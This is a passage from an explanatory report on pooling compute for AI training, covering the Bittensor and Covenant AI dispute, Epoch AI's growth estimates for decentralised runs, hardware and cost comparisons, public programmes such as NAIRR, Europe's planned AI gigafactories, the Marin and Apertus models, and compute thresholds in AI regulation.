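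TAO fell about 15% within two hours of the announcement, from $338 to $285, and traded at around $262 the next day. Much of the anger was directed at Dare. TAO Daily, an outlet that covers the Bittensor community, reports in *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) that Dare sold subnet coins worth about 37,000 TAO, or $10 million, within hours of the announcement. Critics called this a rug pull, in which the people behind a cryptocurrency project sell their coins and leave other investors with the losses. The owner of another subnet said Steeves had built the first versions of two of Covenant AI's subnets and given them to Dare, along with start-up money.

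Some also suspected that insiders had sold before the news. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* cites a trader who said that TAO sales the day before had reached their highest volume since December 2024. High volume is not evidence of who was selling. Dare's own sale gives reason to doubt that principle was the only motive for leaving, but it has no bearing on whether Steeves controls the upgrades.

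Steeves proposed a system in which a team's control of a subnet would depend on how long it committed its coins. Investors would see in advance that an owner was preparing to sell, and could move their support to another team. This would make a sudden exit like Dare's harder, but the people with the most coins would still have the most say.

Open participation has so far spread the work of training more widely than control over it. Contributors' best protection has been the free release of the weights. Covenant AI could leave Bittensor and keep using its model, and anyone else who had downloaded the model could keep using it too. In a network with locked weights, contributors who fell out with the organisers could withdraw their machines but could not take the model with them.

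## How much compute a decentralised network could gather

Using coins, checks and free weights, decentralised networks have so far attracted enough hardware for a training run of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the total for Covenant-72B. That was about a thousandth of the compute for Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI had estimated by late 2025. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations to train, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). That is about 2,000 times the total for Covenant-72B, but it is an outside estimate because OpenAI doesn't publish the number.

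### Whether the trend closes the gap

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training runs were growing fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year:

years to close the gap = ln(gap) / ln(20/5)

A thousandfold gap would close in 5.0 years and a 2,000-fold gap in 5.5 years. Epoch AI also gives 5.5 years, which is mid-2031 when counted from December 2025. It therefore expects no parity this decade, even if decentralised training keeps growing at its past rate. It also says that a network using as many FLOP as a frontier developer would still produce a worse model, because training over slow links wastes some of the compute.

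The 20-fold rate already looks out of date. It starts from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018, and growth from such a low base is easy. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP in November 2024. Covenant-72B, finished by March 2026, used eight times as much, so the record grew a little under fivefold a year between the two. No larger decentralised run has followed, which lowers the average since INTELLECT-1 to about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still puts growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year. At those rates the gap widens. However, two runs are thin evidence for a trend, and one well-funded project could change the decentralised growth rate.

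The networks are also slower than Epoch AI's comparison suggests. Epoch AI put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta. At that speed, Covenant-72B would have taken six days to train, but the run lasted more than three months. Judging by the text each node processed, the nodes whose updates counted had a combined speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so the Atlanta site is about 4,000 times faster. Epoch AI's figure is close to the peak 8-bit speed of the network's chips, which may explain the difference.

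### Folding@home and Bitcoin

To judge how large a network could become, Epoch AI looks at two that already attracted many independent owners. Folding@home is a volunteer project that uses people's spare computer time to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it ran at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that speed gives

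2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about as much as GPT-4 took, 44 times as much as Covenant-72B, and a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

This estimate for volunteers is generous. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay arguing for Pluralis's approach, Long (2024) puts Folding@home's peak at half that speed and says that the peak was temporary and normal capacity was much lower. Protein simulations also divide into separate jobs, so Folding@home's computers didn't have to wait for each other as training nodes do. If slow links tripled the compute needed, even the full 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would only just cover a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. A single company can do far more. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the Atlanta site could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time OpenAI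 took for one.

Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has grown much larger. Its miners earn coins by using machines to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Epoch AI estimates the value of their equipment from the costs of one mining company, IREN. The company spends about $30 million for every 10¹⁸ guesses per second, including power connections and buildings. The whole network makes about 943 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second, so equipping it at IREN's costs would take $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that such a site could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

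Bitcoin's machines can only make those guesses, so an AI network would need all new equipment. The comparison suggests only that a network with good enough rewards could persuade strangers to buy $30 billion of it.

Long prefers to compare electricity use. Bitcoin used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use. Long concludes that a single network has already assembled far more computing than any company controls. But a megawatt of Bitcoin mining costs about $2 million to build on IREN's figures, and a megawatt of AI data centre costs $38 million, so the money needed to build 17 gigawatts of mining would build less than one gigawatt of AI data centres. The AI industry has also caught up in electricity use since Long wrote. Dylan Patel estimates that it is adding about 30 gigawatts in 2026 alone.

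From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It says this would allow three to six more years of growth at the current pace. That seems too long, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The three to six years fit fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which the gap closes, not the rate at which the networks grow. Decentralised training would therefore reach even the Bitcoin-sized limit in about half the time it needs to catch up.

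If the largest decentralised run kept growing 20-fold a year, it would go from 4.8 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in five years. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, or about seven times as much after five years. Even with that improvement, the network would need equipment worth roughly $2 trillion. Frontier developers would face a similar bill, so their growth may well slow first. That would help a network catch up only if its own funding didn't slow as well.

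### Borrowing the world's AI chips

A network might avoid buying anything if it could borrow existing chips. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in December 2025, and every data centre held less than 2% of them. The largest site has since grown to 1.5 million, but the world's stock has also grown quickly. Epoch AI suggests that a significant fraction of these chips could be idle for long periods.

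Training with 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would not take an impossible share. Suppose slow links triple the compute needed and the chips reach 24% of their peak speed, as they did in Pluralis's network. The number of H100-equivalents required is then

3 × 10²⁷ / (990 × 10¹² × 0.24 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.5 million

The network would need as many AI chips as SpaceX's Colossus 2 has, or about 7% of all those sold by the end of 2025. With a ninefold penalty, it would need 4.4 million chips, or 22%.

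But most chips outside the largest sites are busy. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many are idle. The number is probably small, because a shortage raised rental prices by about 30% in 2026 and owners can easily rent out spare hours. A network also can't use chips that are still waiting to be installed.

### What pooled hardware would cost

If the network paid market rent, its bill would depend mainly on how much compute it wasted. The table shows the cost of matching a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at last year's price of about $2 per H100-equivalent hour, and at a price 30% higher. The threefold and ninefold penalties are for 100 and 10,000 copies of the model, and come from the equation Google fitted to its DiLoCo experiments.

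| How the model is trained | At $2.00 an hour | At $2.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre, chips at 40% of peak | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Network at 24% of peak, no other penalty | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Network with a threefold penalty | $7.0 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Network with a ninefold penalty | $21 billion | $27 billion |

The true penalties could be much smaller. Epoch AI is more optimistic because INTELLECT-1 appears to perform about as well as a centrally trained model that took a similar amount of compute. Its test results would place it at about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which dates from about the same time. This is modest evidence that the penalty is small for a network of 14 servers, but weak evidence about networks of thousands. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B is also a small model specialised in programming,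 which makes it an odd comparison for a general model.

Gaming computers would avoid the rent because people already own them, but their owners would still pay for electricity. Nvidia rates its RTX 4090 gaming card at 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 450 watts, compared with 990 trillion and 700 watts for an H100. Six gaming cards therefore match one H100 but draw almost four times as much power.

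With a threefold penalty and chips running at 24% of peak, a 100-day run to match 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly nine million of these cards. By comparison, Pluralis's largest public run had 330 contributor nodes. At full power the cards would use 9.5 terawatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity alone would cost $1.4 billion, as much as renting H100s to do the job in one data centre. The real bill would be somewhat lower because cards draw less power while waiting for data, but the rest of each computer uses electricity too.

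Memory is less of a barrier than it first appears. Long notes that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Training a layer takes about six times that, which still fits on a 24-gigabyte card. Long also mentions Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip that draws about 100 watts and can use 128 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100 has. This comparison leaves out arithmetic speed, which usually limits training.

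Large models are hard to train on gaming cards because each copy needs so many of them. DeepSeek-V3 would take about 8 terabytes during training, so one copy would fill at least 336 cards before counting activations. Every token would have to pass through all of them, in both directions, over home connections. Nine million cards would also hold about 26,000 copies of a model that size, and Google's equation gives an elevenfold penalty for that many copies. The threefold figure is therefore too favourable to gaming cards, unless a network can split each copy across far more of them.

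New data centre hardware would be more efficient, but someone would have to buy it. If $30 billion of equipment lasts five years, its owners need $6 billion a year to recover the price. Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Rising memory prices make the purchase harder still, especially for thousands of small buyers who pay the current price because they can't reserve supplies years ahead as a large buyer can.

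Folding@home's volunteers donated their electricity, and the network peaked in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, when its cause was unusually attractive. Bitcoin's miners get their money from people who buy the coin, and Covenant-72B's contributors got theirs from buyers of TAO, Bittensor's token. This funding can be substantial but is unreliable, as the fall in TAO's price after Covenant AI left Bittensor showed. Pluralis wants contributors to share a model's revenue, but there is none until the model is good enough to sell.

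Long answers that a network can start small and earn money as it grows. It might first adapt open-weight models to narrow uses, such as imitating a voice or making images in a particular style, then use the same software for larger runs as more people join. But anyone can already adapt an open-weight model on a rented server, so a network would need to do it more cheaply or offer something a rented server can't, such as a guarantee that no company can withdraw the model.

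### Large companies can spread training too

Every method that makes slow links usable also works for a company with fast ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one company could train a model with 10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites. Despite the title, this is distributed rather than decentralised training. The sites would be beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre fibre loop would connect them.

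Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training in 100 days, about 100,000 times as much as was used to train Covenant-72B. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per step, the run would take 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allows the exchange of gradients to add at most 5% to each step, or about a quarter of a second.

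The exchange has to go once around the loop, and a signal takes 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of fibre. The links carry 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second, so at 16 bits per weight the exchange takes

4,800 × 5 µs + (72 × 10¹² × 16) / (6 × 10¹⁵) s ≈ 0.024 s + 0.192 s ≈ 0.22 s

which is just within the limit. Each link would have the capacity of 100 million home connections uploading at 60 megabits per second.

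Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, with $290 million going to fibre and $120 million to switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and their servers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

The sites in this design exchange full gradients after every step, so they train the same model that one enormous data centre would, without DiLoCo's penalty. A network of strangers has to accept a worse model or higher costs because its members can't lay their own fibre. A company that wanted to save on fibre could also use Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google has tested across four American regions.

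The design is still only a calculation. Epoch AI acknowledges that these power plants are unlikely to be ready to supply that much power, and it expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Long-distance links between sites can fail, and each site needs its own permits and skilled builders. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need much more communication. The data centre firm Crusoe says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts.

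Large campuses have problems that smaller sites avoid. American utilities take more than 55 months to process a connection request for more than 200 megawatts. They also hesitate to build power lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres that agreed to cut their power use for 22 hours a year. Epoch AI expects companies to spread training over several sites mainly when they need more than 10 gigawatts.

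Some companies have already begun linking data centres on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested a method for training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. In 2026 Google introduced Virgo, a network that lets it treat a whole campus as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link data centres in different regions.

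Smaller cloud companies can buy such links too. The network supplier DriveNets (2026) announced in July that it had joined two WhiteFiber sites, 52 miles apart, into one cluster. The connection carries 111 terabits per second, enough to send the gradient of Llama 3.1 405B in about 0.06 seconds. The announcement comes from the seller and describes tests between racks of chips, so it is better evidence about the link than about training a large model over it.

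### Hardware that data centres cannot use

Advocates reply that an open network can use machines and power that no data centre would use. Long argues that scattered computers need no special cooling, which makes up about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses. They can run beside small, cheap sources of energy, such as a landfill that gives off gas, or use surplus power from wind and solar plants. They also don't need to be busy all the time. A company loses money when a $30,000 chip sits idle, but gaming alone already justifies the price of a gaming computer.

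The saving on cooling is small. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, so cutting that by 40% would save $360 million. The same site costs $38 billion to build, or $7.6 billion a year if it lasts five years. Free cooling would therefore cut the total annual cost by about 4%, and the extra power that gaming cards use for the same work would cost more than this saves.

Cheap energy matters more to a network of gaming cards. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 15, the electricity for the nine million cards would cost about $280 million. But the cards are in people's homes, not at the landfill where the energy is cheap. Anyone who installs machines there has to buy them, which adds back the cost of hardware. Large companies are also looking for spare power and can afford to build next to it.

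Long also argues that price is the wrong test, because the best model takes most of the market and can earn back a high training cost. That reasoning now favours large companies, and it would favour a network only if the network could gather more compute than they do. Long expects this to happen, but the record so far gives little reason to believe it will.

The advocates have a stronger case for machines that would otherwise sit idle and whose owners don't ask to be paid. Some of these belong to large companies, and Epoch AI notes that reusing older hardware is one reason Google and Meta study these methods. The rest would suit reinforcement learning best. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to generating attempts at tasks and synthetic training data. If frontier developers use a growing share of their compute this way, volunteers' machines could do a growing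 share of the same kind of work, starting from a model pretrained elsewhere.

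## Public and donated compute for open models

A government, foundation or university can also pool compute by paying for chips in one data centre and letting outsiders apply for time on them. The chips have fast links and the operator knows its users, so projects need neither DiLoCo's compromises nor Gauntlet's checks on strangers. But many applicants share each machine, and very few get enough of it to train a large model.

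### From application to allocation

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on publicly funded supercomputers with donations from companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, use the time for AI research or teaching, and make their research results public. They submit a proposal of up to three pages with an estimate of the computing they need, and at least two reviewers assess it in a monthly round. A committee with members from every provider then matches successful projects to machines, and may change the amount of computing they receive. A decision can take three months, and setting up access takes another one to three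 weeks. Projects then have at most a year to use their time.

Reviewers look for experience at a similar scale, so a team that has never used a large machine will struggle to justify a request for one. NAIRR also offers small start-up awards, decided within two weeks, which let newcomers run tests before they ask for more compute.

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, show applicants a request that they rate as excellent. It asks for 50,000 GPU-hours as part of a plan for 200 training runs, along with 25,000 hours on another type of chip. On Nvidia's older A100 chips at 40% of peak speed, the GPU-hours provide

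50,000 × 3,600 s × 310 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10²² FLOP

This is less than a twentieth of the compute used for Covenant-72B, but it is generous by academic standards. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey cited in Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Four GPUs running nonstop for a year provide only 35,000 GPU-hours. The survey also found that 85% of respondents had no budget for renting cloud machines.

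The machines are small by industry standards, but how the centres divide them among users matters as much as their size. NAIRR's largest group of H100-class chips, the Vista system in Texas, has 608. Using all of them at 40% of peak, one project could complete a run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, but nobody else could use the system during that time. NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Giving many people a little time is a sensible way to support science, but it rules out training anything near the frontier.

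### The programmes in late 2026

The table compares six public programmes, two of them European. The British and Indian figures are those their governments had announced by the end of 2025.

| Programme | Chips | Money | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR | 1,360 H100-class chips at five centres, plus older chips and company credits | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | US researchers and teachers |
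| EU: AI factories | Largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | – | Researchers, start-ups, smaller companies |
| EU: gigafactories (planned) | Up to seven sites, over 100,000 processors each | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Companies, universities, governments |
| Britain: AI Research Resource | 5,448 GH200s in Isambard-AI, plus a smaller machine | £225 million for Isambard-AI | Researchers and smaller companies |
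| California: CalCompute | None in the founding law | Depends on later state budgets | Public-interest researchers and start-ups |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 of mixed types | 104 billion rupees, including other AI projects | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies |

Each GH200 contains one GPU as fast as an H100, so JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents and Isambard-AI about 5,400. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, about 70 times as many as JUPITER has and more than 1,200 times the number of H100-class chips listed for NAIRR.

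NAIRR probably has less public computing power now than it had at launch. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, put the initial resources at about 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2024. The Summit supercomputer, which was due to close that October, supplied 87.5% of that. The GPUs on NAIRR's 2026 list total roughly 1,800 H100-equivalents, including older models, and scientists in other fields also use many of these machines.

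Funding is also far below the original plan. A federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *NAIRR FAQ*. Even that would cover less than a month of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. The $35 million awarded in September 2026 pays for coordination, a website and user support, not a new cluster. NSF has announced another $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, but it expects states, universities, donors and companies to contribute the hardware. NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law, although senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish it, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

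Europe's plans are much larger. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reports that EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and member states buy supercomputers, supports 19 AI factories and 13 smaller branches. Eligible companies can already apply to the factories for computing time, but the gigafactories are still at the bidding stage, according to Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026).

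The German research ministry describes a gigafactory as a data centre with more than 100,000 AI processors. If seven sites each had 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the total would be

7 × 100,000 × 2.5 = 1.75 million H100-equivalents

That is almost exactly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But EuroHPC will not choose the winners until early 2027, and it allows them 18 months to start operating. Chips bought in 2028 should be faster, which would raise the total, but OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

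The budget suggests a smaller total. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) would build about 0.9 gigawatts, half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Much of the money is also uncertain. Eighteen of the EU's 27 governments have together pledged about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico's reporting. National commitments must at least match the EU's contribution, so these pledges support at most €6 billion of public money. The Dutch government declined to take part, saying it had no room in its budget.

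India relies on private data centres and subsidises the use of their chips. It also makes a few large awards, such as the 4,096 H100s it promised in 2025 to the start-up Sarvam AI to build an Indian language model. That is three times the number of H100-class chips in all of NAIRR. Britain aims to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, which would bring it to about 110,000 H100-equivalents if the starting point is Isambard-AI alone. California is still planning CalCompute, under a law of September 2025 that asked a consortium to design it and report by 1 January 2027.

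### Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, received the largest donation of compute to a single open project that has led to a completed model. Marin publishes its code, data recipe, experiments and training curves while a run is still in progress, whereas most open-weight developers release only the finished weights. Its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit that tries to give academics access to frontier AI methods.

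Marin's early models depended on Google for compute. Google lent 512 TPU chips for an 8-billion-parameter model, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). For a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin used spare chips that Google could take back at any time. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that one person kept that run going on most days. The training loss jumped repeatedly, and Hall's team had to alter the model and move to a more stable set of chips to finish the run.

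In 2026 the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, paid for a much larger block of compute. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, says the Marin team received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on 15 July. They amount to about 1,900 H100-equivalents, slightly more than all the GPUs on NAIRR's list.

The new model is a mixture of experts. Most of its weights sit in alternative blocks called experts, and each token passes through only 8 of the 384 in a layer, plus two that every token uses. As a result, only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters are active for each token. Over 18 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives

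6 × 23 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ for the planned run, which included slightly more text. By either figure, Marin used at least five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, a little under half as much as Kimi K2.5, and about 1/400 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Training began in mid-August. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the expected end of pretraining, but the run finished on 5 November. The caution of Dial's team contributed a lot to that speed. The team had a fixed deadline and asked every week whether another week of tuning would produce a better model than starting at once. It avoided designs that differed much from two earlier models, whose final losses had come within 1% of the forecast. It also used the month before launch to look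 for faults. One fault appeared only on GPUs, about once in 10,000 steps in a tenth of the runs, and caused the size of the output layer's weights to collapse.

The chips averaged only about a fifth of their peak 16-bit speed over roughly 80 days of training, no better than Covenant-72B's scattered servers. A mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently because a token's experts may be on different chips, and the team had to write its own software to pass tokens between them. Renting the same chips for 80 days would cost $7 million to $10 million at the prices used earlier for H100-equivalents.

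Most of a model's cost can come from work outside the final training run. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained an open model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips in 33 days. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the cost at about $20 million. At roughly $5 per chip-hour, the final run would account for about $8 million of that. Marin used little compute to prepare for its final run. The small models it trained to predict that run's loss took about 1% as much compute as the run itself, and the two earlier models took about 9%.

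The result is a base model, which still needs further training. If Marin's methods are average and efficiency triples each year, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in November would achieve about as much as Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ did in January. Marin would then be about ten months behind the best open-weight models, and further behind the closed ones.

That may be optimistic, because Kimi K2.5 had extensive later training. The best guide is Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter Marin model that has been through that stage. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, places it nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. Donated chips do not solve two problems he describes: little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and the open software is immature. He says other start-ups buy private data and hire large engineering teams.

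### Apertus

Switzerland has shown that a public centre can train a large model if it reserves enough of its supercomputer. In September 2025 the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. They trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens in over a thousand languages, using up to 4,096 GH200s in Alps, the national supercomputer. By the rule of thumb, that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times Marin's total and slightly more than Kimi K2.5's.

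Despite equal compute, Apertus is much weaker than Kimi K2.5, which came out four months later. Its developers found it about level on general language tests with Llama 3.1 70B, which was then more than a year old. Some of the difference comes from choices that served other aims. The developers honoured website owners' requests not to use their text for AI, including requests made after the text was collected, and devoted much of the training to languages that add little to scores on English tests. Apertus also uses all its parameters for every token, and had nothing comparable to Kimi's reinforcement learning. A public programme that pays only for chips should therefore expect to trail companies that also pay for data and experienced engineers.

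### Donors, suppliers and delays

Projects that rely on donated compute have to adapt to their donors. Marin's team had to move its entire training system from Google's chips to Nvidia's, and the Huang Foundation's grant covers only about a year of compute. NAIRR has had the same difficulty. AIwire (2024) reported that Nvidia was providing a dedicated cluster of 32 servers for training runs lasting weeks or months. By January 2026, NAIRR listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

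Donated compute can still achieve a lot before the donation ends. Voltage Park, a small cloud company, promised NAIRR a million H100-hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. Those hours would rent for about $2 million and could supply more than half of the compute for Marin's run if they all went to one project. Marin's published weights and methods would also remain available if the foundation stopped paying.

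Public programmes rely less on any single donor but depend on the same chip suppliers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help future gigafactories obtain hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. A site in Spain would reduce Europe's dependence on American clouds but would still need American chips.

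They are also slow. The Commission announced the gigafactories in 2025 and opened the tender in July 2026. It has since moved the November deadline to 30 December for the group of sites that includes Spain's bid. The first sites will probably open in the second half of 2028. Marin received its chips and completed its run in under four months because CoreWeave already had a data centre for them. Governments could also get compute sooner by renting more existing capacity, though during a shortage they would be bidding against OpenAI and Anthropic.

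Another objection is that the money goes to organisations that are already strong. Spain's bidders include the telecommunications company Telefónica and Banco Santander, and much of any gigafactory's budget will go to chip makers. OpenAI and Anthropic give NAIRR access to their models, which helps researchers but encourages them to build on products they cannot inspect. Access is also uneven among universities. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive institutions had about 71% of the users of NSF's shared computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

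EuroHPC argues that the gigafactories need a public customer to attract private investors, who will cover at least 65% of the cost. Under the plan, the EU and member states buy computing time rather than the machines, so investors bear part of the risk that the chips become outdated. Investors also bear the risk that too few other customers appear, and critics doubt that the business case is sound.

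Ellen Zegura, who leads NSF's computing directorate, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful AI systems, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants researchers to stay close enough to the frontier to test an idea and then scale it up. Some research needs much less compute. According to Open Athena, a one-billion-parameter genome model built on Marin's software competes with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2, using about 1,980 times less training compute. Work of this kind can depend more on a good idea and a few thousand GPU-hours than on access to the largest cluster.

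### A shared laboratory

Some researchers want governments to jointly fund one laboratory, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit known for its open datasets, petitioned for a publicly funded international facility that would train open models on at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. It would have been one of the largest AI clusters in the world. A year later xAI had about as many chips at Colossus 1, and the largest site now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips.

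The €30 billion planned for Europe's gigafactories would buy enough capacity for a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it were all spent on one site, based on Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt site. If the money were divided equally among seven sites, each could support a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used in 2025, and only if the site served no other users during the run. But EuroHPC requires the sites to be in at least seven countries, and governments would probably pledge less to a laboratory in another country.

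A joint laboratory would also be harder to share than CERN. Physicists from every member state can use the same measurements, and members lose nothing by publishing them. A frontier model has commercial and military value, so members would have to agree on who could use it and whether to release the weights. They would also need to match salaries at OpenAI and Google.

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Unlike LAION's laboratory, which would help open projects compete with the large companies, the consortium would replace those companies with a single government-controlled developer and concentrate frontier compute more than the market has.

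## What decentralised training does to rules based on compute

A government that wanted to reserve frontier AI for one consortium would have to find every other large training run in the world. The laws in force mostly only require developers to test and report on large models, and training compute determines which models count as large. But even these laws work best when a known company trains each large model on machines it controls.

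### Why regulators count compute

Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track, whereas chips are physical objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make chips easier to regulate. Large amounts of compute are detectable, because a big training run needs buildings and a lot of power. Compute is excludable, because a government can stop a buyer from getting advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, because anyone with the right records can count FLOP. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that only a few companies make the chips, so governments have few firms to deal with.

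GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes three ways governments can use compute to govern AI. They can monitor it to find out who is developing what, subsidise or limit access to it, or build restrictions into the hardware. Monitoring usually starts with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny of a model. Thresholds suit this purpose because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

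### The thresholds and the runs so far

The European Union has two thresholds and California has one. The newest federal scheme in the United States uses test results instead.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video | Keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
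| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework |
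| US executive order of June 2026 | Results on secret government benchmarks | None; developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release |

The EU duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later in August 2026, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

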